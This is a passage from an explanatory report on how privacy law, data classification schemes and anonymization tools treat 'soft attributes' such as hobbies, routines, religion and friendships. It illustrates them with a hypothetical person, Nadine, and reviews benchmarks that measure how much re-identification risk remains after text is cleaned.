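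The second part of the change would have mattered most for profiles. A European company that sold phone location records without names, like those The Pillar used to expose the priest, could have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no means of naming anyone, even if its customers did. The argument might have failed, since identifying a phone's owner may take little more than a map, but regulators would have had to defeat it one company at a time. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

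National governments have also rejected the new test. A compromise text of May 2026 already left it out, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a Truth on the Market commentary critical of how regulators apply the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position. According to White, the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with pseudonyms.

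In the German news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two sides and the Commission will negotiate. *Ranking* (2026), by noyb, an Austrian group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, counts more than 1,000 privacy amendments tabled by members of the Parliament, so the result is hard to predict. Until a new law passes, both definitions and the CJEU's reading of them remain unchanged.

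Other parts of the package still affect soft attributes. The Council's position would let companies train AI on personal data, even when it is linked to people's real names, if they have a legitimate interest, although people could object. The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for AI. Developers would have to try to keep special-category data out of their training sets and delete any they found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the model from using the data in its answers. These safeguards would help someone whose diagnosis appears in the data but would do little about inference, because a model can learn how hobbies relate to politics from people who talk openly about both, and then apply the pattern to Nadine.

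### Inferring religion from a face

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired sets of biometric data, and it allows some police uses. The European Parliament approved amendments to the act in June 2026 that, according to its press release, *AI Act* (2026), keep the law's main provisions.

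Whether the ban applies depends on what the software bases its guess on. A company may not sell software that guesses from Nadine's photograph that she is a Quaker, even if she consents. If the software makes the same guess from her Sunday routine, this ban doesn't apply, but the company must comply with Article 9, which allows the guess with her explicit consent. The act's list also omits health, so the ban doesn't cover software that looks for signs of illness in a face. The omission is probably deliberate, because doctors want such tools.

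### Inferences in American law

States have written most of the American rules on profiling. California's Consumer Privacy Act is the clearest about inferences. It counts them as personal information when they are drawn from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behaviour, attitudes, intelligence, abilities or aptitudes.

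California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in a March 2022 opinion that people can generally demand to see the inferences a company has generated about them. The company must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information listed in the California Consumer Privacy Act and used it to build a profile. It would have to disclose that it had labeled a customer a likely homeowner or a probable Democrat, but not a full postal code it had worked out only to deliver a parcel. The company needn't reveal its algorithm, but if it wants to withhold an inference as a trade secret, it has to prove that the inference is a trade secret.

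In Bonta's view, the act also covers inferences that a company draws from public records, even though the records themselves are exempt. The act now also exempts information that people have lawfully made public themselves. On the same reasoning, Nadine's open forum posts would be exempt, but a company's guess about her politics based on those posts would not. This partly answers the complaint that she can't object to the use of things she published, because she can ask to see the guess and to have it corrected if it is wrong, though she has no claim over the posts.

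California also has a list of sensitive personal information, which includes religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation, precise location and the contents of private messages, but not political opinions. People can tell a company to limit its use of listed facts only if the company uses them to infer characteristics about someone. A gym that records a member's injury so that her trainer can plan around it doesn't have to offer this option, but it would if it used the injury to predict what she might buy.

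Other states have similar lists but treat inferences differently. Virginia's law protects data "revealing" religious beliefs or a health diagnosis but doesn't specify whether an inference can reveal them. Colorado's rules, which took effect in 2023, do cover inferences. For example, location data showing that someone visited a mosque become sensitive if a company uses them to infer the person's religion. Washington's 2023 health data law expressly covers health information that a company derives from other data, by algorithm or otherwise. It would cover a pregnancy score calculated from purchases of lotion and mineral supplements.

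Colorado's and Washington's rules avoid the problem of the supermarket receipt because they apply when somebody makes the inference, so a shop can hold receipts for years without holding health data. The weakness is that the shop can sell the receipts to somebody else who makes the inference, perhaps in another state or in secret.

The Federal Trade Commission has addressed that weakness for location data by listing sensitive places. In January 2024 it announced an order barring the data broker X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic, from selling data that show visits to places such as medical facilities, religious organisations and domestic abuse shelters. That December, it accused another broker, Gravy Analytics, of inferring people's medical decisions, political activities and religious views from their movements and selling those inferences. The resulting order also restricts how the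 company uses data on visits to sensitive places.

Under orders like these, a broker can't sell data showing that Nadine's phone is at a Quaker meeting house on Sunday mornings. It may still be able to sell data about her visits to the pool, if it has consent to use her location. The orders bind only the companies that the FTC has pursued. They rest on its general power to stop unfair practices, which requires it to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. So the FTC has to argue harm in each case and relies less on a list of data types.

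### Solove's argument about inference

For Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, rules of all these kinds face the same difficulty. He makes two arguments.

The first concerns consent. Most privacy laws require a company to tell people what it collects and let them agree or refuse. But people can't weigh the risk of sharing a fact if they don't know what else it will reveal. A shopper who lets a store record that she bought lotion can in effect tell it that she is pregnant. Since AI finds patterns that nobody expected, even an honest company couldn't list in advance everything it might learn. Solove calls the idea that people control their data under such conditions "a complete farce".

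Solove also argues that laws listing sensitive data have no good option, because ordinary facts can reveal sensitive ones. If a law protects only facts that are sensitive on their face, companies can get around it by inferring the same facts from shopping or location data. If it also protects the data that make those inferences possible, nearly all personal data become sensitive, and companies can't comply.

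Some of his evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. He writes that researchers could infer party affiliation from Facebook Likes 85% of the time and race 95% of the time. Those figures are areas under the curve, not the share of correct guesses. He also relies on the Target story and on an overview of 327 studies of inference, but the number of studies is little evidence of how well anyone can predict a particular trait.

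The argument about consent still holds after these corrections, because it depends only on people being unable to foresee what others will infer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants mostly couldn't, even from four short comments. Nadine's consent to a swimming app can't sensibly extend to a conclusion about her health that nobody has yet thought to draw.

The argument about lists is less complete. Colorado and Washington avoid both of his bad options by regulating the inference of a listed trait and leaving the raw data alone. This works when a company sets out to identify Muslims or pregnant women, but it works badly when software sorts people without naming the trait. A model trained to predict who will repay a loan might learn to give lower scores to people who share the habits of one religious group, even though nobody at the bank inferred anyone's religion. A company could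 also make a list of people who like certain foods and shops, and leave its customers to notice what the people on it have in common.

### A law of everything

Broad definitions also have drawbacks, which the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova described in a 2018 article about the EU's concept of personal data. Regulators treat information as relating to a person if its content is about them, if somebody uses it to evaluate or influence them, or if using it is likely to affect them. Purtova applied this test to a street in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, where researchers and officials used sensors and rainfall records to predict disorder among people on a night out. She argued that even the rainfall data could plausibly be personal data, because they used it to predict and influence how people in the street would behave.

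She feared that as sensors and software spread, data protection would become "the law of everything". The GDPR attaches a long set of duties to all personal data. If authorities had to enforce those duties everywhere, they would fail to do it properly, and people would come to see the law as unreasonable and ignore it.

Truth on the Market has since used Purtova's phrase to argue that the authorities have applied the GDPR too broadly and would read any new exemption narrowly. Purtova was concerned that people would lose protection. She suggested that lawmakers stop making protection depend on whether data are personal and look for remedies for the harms that information causes, rather than narrow the definition of personal data.

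The GDPR scales some duties to the risk, so its broad scope alone doesn't make it unworkable. A club with a spreadsheet of members has much less to do than a broker that profiles a million people. Broad scope is a more serious problem for Article 9, which forbids processing unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and "legitimate interests" isn't one of them. If the CJEU extended Article 9 to weak clues, ordinary shops would need explicit consent to keep sales records, and they would ask for it with another checkbox that most customers wouldn't read.

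### Regulating the use or the inference

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove proposes that laws should depend on how organisations use data and on the harm or risk that follows. The kind of data would matter only as evidence of the risk. This suits soft attributes, because the harm a fact can do depends on who has it. A motorcycle dealer and an insurer could hold the same list of bikers under different rules. Such laws would strongly protect Nadine's swimming times from anyone who might pass them to her former partner, but would restrict the lifeguard very little.

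A rule based on harm is also much harder to apply than a list of sensitive categories. A clerk can check whether a file contains someone's religion, but can only guess what a buyer will do with a list of swimmers, or whether the buyer will resell it. Companies would make most of these judgments themselves and would have reasons to find the risk small. Regulators would usually learn of a mistake only after someone was hurt. A law that requires actual or likely harm also would not address the objection that compiling a profile is wrong in itself.

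In 2019, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and the ethics of technology, argued that EU law gives people weaker rights over conclusions about them than over the facts they supply. A person can easily correct a wrong address, but it is much less clear how she could correct an opinion that she is a bad credit risk. Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions.

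Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could then challenge the result. For example, the Danish benefits agency using the "Really Single" algorithm would have had to explain what it meant by an unusual living pattern, why that suggested fraud, and how often the algorithm was wrong. An insurer that raised premiums using a list on which only 15% of people rode motorcycles would fail on reliability alone.

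Accuracy doesn't help someone who objects to a correct guess. If a model could infer from Nadine's shopping that she had a serious illness, improving the model would make things worse for her. The duty to explain why the data are an acceptable basis could protect her, but people disagree about what is acceptable, and a court would have to decide whether an insurer may look at groceries when it may already ask about smoking. The right would also cover only important decisions, so it wouldn't apply to most advertising.

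All these rules are easier to apply to companies and public bodies than to individuals. The GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities was written for things like address books and family photographs, but it might also cover a man who pays a few dollars for an AI agent to find where his former wife swims, as long as he keeps the answer to himself. Stalking laws may cover what he does next, but they seldom give anyone a reason to stop the search.

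## How datasets, software and companies classify soft attributes

Most decisions about facts like Nadine's are made without a lawyer. A hospital that wants to share 10,000 nurses' notes runs them through software, and a chat assistant decides within seconds which parts of a conversation to remember. Such software works from a list of the kinds of information that count as private, so whoever wrote the list has already decided how the software will treat information about her radios, her swims, her faith and her friendship with Paul.

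### Schemes for text

Researchers who work on text have mostly asked whether a fact identifies somebody and whether it is sensitive. Ildikó Pilán and colleagues asked both questions in 2022 for the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a collection of 1,268 judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators marked phrases that could identify the person a case was about as direct identifiers or quasi-identifiers. They separately marked phrases that revealed confidential matters, such as beliefs, politics, ethnicity, health or sex life, so "Quaker" could be both a quasi-identifier and confidential. Hobbies have no label of their own, but an annotator could mark one as a quasi-identifier in a judgment where it would help somebody find the applicant.

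In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed annotators to consider only what people could infer from public information. This kind of judgement suits soft attributes, because whether a hobby identifies someone depends on everything else in the document. But it is slow and expensive, so most software uses a fixed list instead.

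Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, built a test for chat assistants that remember their users. They defined private information as direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers and confidential attributes, and turned that definition into a fixed list of 37 types, including name, age, occupation, diagnosis, bank account, marital status and number of children. They put interests on a separate list of "non-private preferences", which covers music, books, games, sports, fitness, pets and eight other everyday subjects. Neither list includes religion or friends.

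The division determines how the assistant stores information. The system makes private details vaguer before adding them to its searchable memory, so an email address becomes something like "user@email.com". It keeps the exact address in a protected store and retrieves it only if a task requires it and the user agrees. Preferences go into the searchable memory unchanged, so Nadine's radios would be available for any later conversation. So would some facts that people might well want to protect, because the list of non-private preferences also includes how a user copes with difficulties, how they tend to respond to stress, and which mental health topics they prefer.

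The researchers counted a reply as an unnecessary use of private information only if it contained an exact private value that the task didn't need or the user hadn't authorised. An assistant that brought up someone's interests in the wrong setting would not be penalised. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture every risk and that even vaguer details might help to re-identify someone.

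Du and colleagues divided the facts that AutoProfiler inferred about Reddit users into personally identifiable information and "sensitive personal information", which they defined as sensitive but not easily linkable to an individual. The identifiable group covers identifiers, demographic details, background (such as occupation and education) and geography. The sensitive group covers health, finance, relationships, behaviour, secrets and assets. Friends come under relationships and routines under behaviour, while hobbies and religion aren't mentioned. About 56% of the inferred facts fell into the sensitive group.

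This scheme doesn't allow a fact to be in both groups, so it works badly for soft attributes. Nadine's friendship with Paul counts as sensitive, but it also helps identify her, as do her swimming times. Du and colleagues say the classification is "by no means complete or perfect".

### A level for facts that are risky in combination

*Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for photographs that accounts for combinations of details. It sorts each detail in an image into one of four levels, using four questions answered in order until the first yes.

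1. Is the detail permanently tied to one person, and enough to identify them by itself? Recognisable faces and passport numbers are at this level.
2. Is it assigned to a person, or does it reveal something sensitive about them? Full names, diagnoses and religious beliefs are here.
3. Could it help identify or profile someone when combined with other details? This level includes age, occupation, city and hobbies such as running marathons.
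4. Is it generally harmless but private in some situations? Examples are an expensive watch and the inside of a home.

The third level is very close to a soft attribute. It includes Nadine's radios and swims, because one of its attributes covers sports, routines and hobbies together. Her faith is at the second level, along with politics and sexual orientation. The scheme does not include friendships, although it puts people in the background of a photograph at the fourth level.

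Tsaprazlis and colleagues then convert the levels into a score between 0 and 1. They count the attributes present at each level and multiply the counts by 330, 30, 5 and 1, from the top level to the bottom. They chose these weights so that one attribute outweighs all the attributes at lower levels combined. The taxonomy has ten attributes at the second level, five at the third and four at the fourth, so an image with all of them reaches 10 × 30 + 5 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 329, one point less than the 330 for a single face.

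This rule works against the purpose of the scheme, because no number of third-level facts can add up to a second-level risk. An image that reveals a person's age, gender, location, activities and lifestyle scores about 0.49, while one that reveals only a first name on a sports shirt scores 0.51 because first names are at the second level, even though most investigators would rather have the first image. The scheme also records only whether an activity is visible, so a photograph of Nadine mending a radio next to her swimming bag counts as one activity, though the two together reveal much more about her. The researchers acknowledge that weighting everything within a level equally is a simplification, and that some combinations may be much more revealing than others.

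People also find the third level hard to apply. When 17 doctoral students labelled 65 of the images, they agreed on 94.5% of the second-level judgments but only 80% of the third-level ones. Language models that can read images tend to treat privacy as all or nothing. Across 6,736 images, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the right level 40% of the time when the researchers only asked it for a score, and 70% of the time when they gave it the full taxonomy. Its most common mistake was to place intermediate images at the safe end of the scale. The 70% figure may overstate its accuracy, because Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two models that had labelled the images.

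### Vocabularies, advertisers and leaks

Organisations also have to describe the data they hold, whether or not the data are risky. In 2019 a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, created the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a standard set of machine-readable terms that companies can use to state what personal data they process. *Is Your Model Sensitive?* (Gambarelli, Gangemi and Tripodi, 2022) describes a version from December 2022 with 206 categories of personal data.

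The vocabulary groups most of these categories by the part of life they concern. Internal data, such as preferences and beliefs, can't be observed directly. External data include behaviour and physical traits, and social data include family, friends and public life. Other groups cover finance, tracking and a person's history. All four facts about Nadine have an obvious place, which is unusual. The vocabulary marks the kinds of data that EU law protects more strictly but doesn't otherwise rank the categories, so a company could correctly declare that it holds data about friends and preferences without learning whether it should worry about them.

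Data brokers and advertising companies sort facts by what advertisers want to buy. In *What do they know about me?* (Rao, Schaub and Sadeh, 2015), eight people looked up the profiles that BlueKai, Google and Yahoo had compiled about them. The profiles had from about 10 to about 570 entries. The researchers sorted these entries into seven types that the industry commonly used: demographic, geographic, technical, predictive, psychographic, behavioural and life events. "Psychographic" is the marketing term for interests and attitudes, so Nadine's radios would fit there.

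The companies grouped religion with demographic facts such as age and home ownership. None of the profiles Rao and colleagues saw included a person's religion, but company documents listed religious affiliation among the data the companies held. The documents also listed household details, such as the number and ages of children and whether an elderly parent or a smoker lived in the home. None of the seven types covered friends. This evidence is more than ten years old, and it shows how the industry thought about such facts rather than what any particular broker sells today.

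Segment names can hide a trait as well as reveal one. The FTC's 2014 study found segments called "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", both with a high concentration of low-income Latinos and African Americans. Neither name would alert someone checking a list for race.

Advertising platforms have tried to restrict sensitive topics by name. In January 2022, Meta removed targeting options that referred to causes, organisations or public figures related to health, race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, such as "Catholic Church" and "Jewish holidays". Advertisers could still target people by ordinary interests and upload their own customer lists. Since February 2024, EU law has also banned online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with special-category data.

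A rule against targeting by sensitive topic would stop advertisers from selecting people interested in Quakerism. It would do much less to stop them from using an interest that is common among Quakers, just as an interest in one news site could stand in for race in the earlier finding. Platforms could test how closely each interest tracks a sensitive trait, but they would need to know their users' traits to do it.

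Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether a data leak included their email address, has perhaps the simplest scheme. Its creator, the security researcher Troy Hunt, labels each leak with the kinds of data it contained. Besides passwords and phone numbers, the labels include personal interests, drinking habits, smoking habits, religions, relationship statuses and social connections. The labels aren't ranked, but the site treats some whole leaks as sensitive and hides them from public searches. One is the leak from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, because merely being listed as a member was dangerous.

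### Where the four facts go

The table shows how these schemes would treat Nadine, along with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for removing personal information from text.

| Scheme | Repairs old radios | Swims every weekday morning | Is a Quaker | Is friends with Paul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text Anonymization Benchmark | No label of its own | No label of its own | Confidential | Paul's name, if it helps identify her |
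| Memory benchmark | Non-private preference | Non-private preference, as an interest in sport or fitness | Missing | Missing, though marital status and children are private |
| Image taxonomy | Level 3 of 4 | Level 3 of 4 | Level 2 of 4 | Missing |
| AutoProfiler | Not mentioned | Sensitive | Not mentioned | Sensitive |
| Data Privacy Vocabulary | Internal: preference | External: behaviour | Internal: belief | Social: friends |
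| Data broker profiles | Psychographic | Behavioural | Demographic | Missing, except for her household |
| Have I Been Pwned | Personal interests | Only some habits, such as drinking | Religions | Social connections |
| Presidio | Missing | May remove the time, but not the swimming | Removes the word "Quaker" | Removes Paul's name |

The schemes disagree most about her radio hobby. The image researchers classify it as a risk when combined with other details, the memory benchmark classifies it as harmless, and a broker treats it as a selling point. Her routine is almost as hard to classify. The memory benchmark would probably store it as a taste for swimming and omit the time she swims, which is the most dangerous part. The schemes treat religion most consistently, partly because data protection law singles it out, but one list omits it and another includes it as an ordinary demographic fact.

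Classification schemes have the most gaps around friendship. Many describe one person at a time and can list a spouse or a number of children, but not a friend like Paul. Those that do include friends mostly treat them as information about Nadine and have no way to record that Paul has an interest in that information too.

Users don't rate soft attributes as especially risky either. *Adanonymizer* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 221 people in China about the risk of giving chatbots 74 types of information, grouped into 14 categories. On a scale from 1 to 7, information used to verify identity scored highest, at 5.86, and exercise scored lowest, at 3.39. Participants would probably have worried least about Nadine's swimming. But they rated each type separately, so the survey didn't measure how risky they would find exercise data combined with a workplace and a friend's name.

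### What detectors leave in

Classifications matter most in practice when software uses them to decide what to delete. Most such software relies on named entity recognition, in which a model labels words that name a person, place, organisation or other listed type. Many tools also use rules to find items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers. The software deletes or masks what it has labelled and leaves the rest unchanged.

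A nurse might write, "Nadine swims at seven every weekday and repairs old radios. She is a Quaker. Her friend Paul, who runs the bicycle shop, will drive her home." Presidio would look for both names and remove them. Its type for national, religious and political groups should catch "Quaker", but if the nurse had written instead that Nadine goes to meeting on Sundays, there would be no group name to catch. Its type for dates and times might remove "at seven every weekday". The swimming itself, the radios and the bicycle shop would stay in the note because they match no type on its list.

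Software can learn to recognise less rigid kinds of fact. Gambarelli and colleagues collected sentences and labelled them with 61 categories of personal data. Their best model distinguished sentences with sensitive content from the rest 98% of the time and chose the right category about 78% of the time. Deciding what to delete is harder, because removing every mention of a preference or an activity would make most notes useless, while removing only the risky ones would require identifying which combinations are rare.

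A tool can remove nearly all the personal details it is designed to detect and still do little to prevent identification. Du and colleagues used a Microsoft Azure tool to mask tweets by the public figures in their study, and checked 500 of the results by hand. The tool had removed between 90% and 100% of the names, places, numbers and other types of information it was designed to detect. GPT-4 could still name 92% of the account holders, down from 98% before masking.

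The researchers' ten Reddit users resemble ordinary people more than public figures do. When the researchers repeated their LinkedIn search using only the facts that a commercial detector had found in each user's posts, between 340 and 620 candidates remained, compared with five or fewer when they used AutoProfiler's facts. The gap may be smaller for less identifiable users, but a user who had checked her posts with the detector would have greatly underestimated her risk of being identified.

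### Tests of masked text

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing soft attributes. It assumes that an attacker knows three facts about somebody and wants to learn the rest from a cleaned dataset. In one example, the dataset includes a medical record about a 24-year-old woman who feels sad and has begun to smoke marijuana. The attacker knows that she goes to a book club, sleeps in each morning and lost her job as a physical therapist three months ago. The cleaned record omits her exact age but still mentions a weekly social gathering, sleeping in and a recent job loss. The attacker can use those details to pick out her record and then read about her mood, weight and marijuana use.

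The researchers repeated this with patient descriptions from American medical licensing exams and with real ChatGPT conversations. Software broke each record into single claims, chose three at random and reworded them, since an attacker rarely has the exact text. It then searched the cleaned dataset for the record that best matched them. A language model judged how much of the original record the attacker could learn.

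After Azure's tool had cleaned the medical records, 74% of the information was still available, compared with 85% without any cleaning. The uncleaned figure was below 100% because the search sometimes chose the wrong record. Much of the information would be expected to remain, since the tool was meant to remove identifiers and patient descriptions consist mostly of symptoms and test results. The attacker still found the right record 79% of the time, down from 92% before cleaning. Real attackers would probably do worse, since they seldom know that their target is in the dataset and have to rely on whatever they can find out.

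In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured whether an attacker could work out who a text was about. They created 100 profiles from real US census records. Each had five indirect identifiers, such as date of birth, state, occupation and marital status, and one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 then wrote medical conversations, chatbot exchanges and meeting transcripts that included these facts. Depending on the text, the facts appeared in standard form, in unusual form (such as slang or odd formatting) or, for the indirect identifiers only, by implication.

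After each tool cleaned the texts, the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the attacker. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier or a set of facts likely to fit fewer than five people in the United States, a threshold in line with common k-anonymity rules.

| Cleaning method | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
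| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to remove personal information | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure did best overall, partly because it deleted a lot of text that identified nobody. When the facts were in standard form, the tools usually caught the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from the indirect ones. When the facts were only implied, the average tool made hardly any difference. Presidio did worse in Spanish and Chinese, where it failed to protect 88% and 86% of people, compared with 48% in a smaller set of English texts.

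These rates apply to people who are easy to identify. Krčo and colleagues kept a profile only if its five indirect identifiers had a more than 90% chance of identifying the right American. They also needed to know how common each combination of facts was, so they used facts that the census records, which leaves out hobbies, routines, faith and friends. The benchmark is therefore only an indirect guide to the risk from soft attributes, and a text that mentioned Nadine's radios as well as her date of birth would be riskier than its score suggested.

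Oh and colleagues asked what an attacker could learn about everybody mentioned in a text. Their benchmark, SPIA, has 675 documents, made up of 144 of the European court judgments and 531 artificial online posts. Annotators identified 1,712 people in them and recorded 7,040 facts that a reader could find or infer, such as age, nationality, occupation and relationship. After a tool has cleaned a document, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tries to infer the facts again. The main score is the share it can no longer recover:

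collective protection = 1 − (facts still inferred ÷ facts inferable from the original)

A second score calculates this share for each person and averages the results, so minor figures count as much as the main one. Suppose a judgment reveals ten facts about the applicant and two about a witness, and after cleaning the attacker can still infer three of the applicant's and both of the witness's. Collective protection is 1 − 5/12, or 58%. The applicant has 70% protection and the witness has none, so the average is only 35%.

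On the court judgments, a detector trained on such documents masked 94% of the words and phrases it was supposed to find, including nearly all the direct identifiers. Collective protection was 33%, so the attacker could still infer about two thirds of the facts. On the posts, the same detector masked 88% and protected 60%. The posts averaged about 260 characters, compared with 3,900 for the judgments, and gave the attacker less context.

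The 33% result shows that the share of phrases a tool removes is a bad measure of what it protects, though software companies often advertise that share. It doesn't mean that two thirds of the people were identifiable, because the score gives a person's sex the same weight as their passport number, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, and a reader can often infer someone's sex from a single pronoun. None of their 15 categories is a hobby, a habit or a religion.

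### Rewriting against an attacker

A tool can test what an attacker would infer from a text and revise it until the attacker fails, rather than searching for listed words. Staab and colleagues, who had measured how well GPT-4 infers traits from Reddit comments, developed a method that uses language models as both attacker and editor.

1. One model plays the attacker. It reads the text, guesses a set of traits such as age, location and occupation, and explains which clues it used.
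2. Another model rewrites the text to remove those clues or make them vaguer.
3. The attacker tries again on the new version, and the cycle repeats.

Three research groups have since tested this method independently. Krčo and colleagues found that it cut re-identification from 100% to 2% when the facts were in standard form, and from 98% to 18% when they were in unusual form, far lower than any other tool in the study achieved. But they had given the method the exact list of 15 kinds of identifier that the texts might contain. When they gave it a random five of the 15, the rates were 44% and 64%, little better than the average tool's 44% and 69%. With Presidio's general list, the rates were 56% and 84%.

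So the method still depends on a list, but of traits to guard instead of words to find. A long list seems much safer than a short one, because adding ten unnecessary traits to the full 15 raised the first rate only from 2% to 8%. A list of traits suits soft attributes better than a list of words. If Nadine's radios help the attacker guess her occupation, the method will detect them even though nobody listed hobbies.

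The method may miss details that reveal none of the traits on its list. An attacker like the one in Xin and colleagues' test already knows that Nadine repairs radios, so he doesn't need to infer it, and he uses it to find her record. The method still protected more than Azure's tool in that test. It left 47% of the information in the medical records and 54% in the conversations, while Azure's tool left 74% in both. Xin and colleagues attribute much of what remained to claims outside the method's list of traits. The attacker found the right medical record 54% of the time.

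The extra protection made the records less useful. A language model answered 69% of the exam questions correctly from the original patient descriptions, 67% after Azure's tool had cleaned them, and 62% after rewriting. With no description it got 44%, so rewriting removed seven of the 25 percentage points that the descriptions had added. GPT-4o rated the coherence of the rewritten records at 3.05, down from 3.79 for the originals. Rewriting did less damage to the conversations. Researchers could still sort them into topics about as accurately as before, but their coherence rating fell from 4.09 to 3.51.

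Stronger privacy guarantees reduced the data's usefulness far more. Xin and colleagues also trained a model on the medical records with differential privacy and had it write artificial records. These hid at least 90% of the original information, but a model given them answered only about 42% of the questions, slightly fewer than with no records.

Oh and colleagues found that the gain from rewriting depends on the document. On the short posts, rewriting with GPT-4.1 raised collective protection to 87%, compared with 60% for the trained detector, and both methods scored 0.82 out of 1 for usefulness. On the court judgments, rewriting reached only 36%, compared with 33% for the detector. Telling GPT-4.1 to find and blank out listed kinds of personal information worked better there, protecting 67% of the facts, though it scored 0.75 for usefulness, compared with 0.86 for rewriting. The attackers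 and most of the tools in these studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models would probably improve both the attacks and the protection.

The method did poorly on the judgments partly because it protects one chosen person. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, protection was 47% for the applicants but only 36% on average over all the facts about everyone in the judgments. If Nadine used the method on a long post about herself, clues about Paul might well remain and could lead back to her. On short posts, protecting the author often helped protect other people too. In one example, "Married life with Lisa" became "Life with others", which hides both Lisa and the marriage.

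Somebody also has to decide how much usefulness to give up for privacy, and the right amount differs between a hospital and a person asking a chatbot for advice. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Adanonymizer, lets the user choose. She drags a point on a panel towards more privacy or better answers, and the tool changes her message to match before she sends it. In a trial with 36 people, users spent less time editing with it than with the alternatives and preferred it overall. But the tool uses the survey's ratings to help decide which types of information to disguise. Survey participants rated exercise the least risky category, so Nadine's morning swim would probably be among the last details it disguised.
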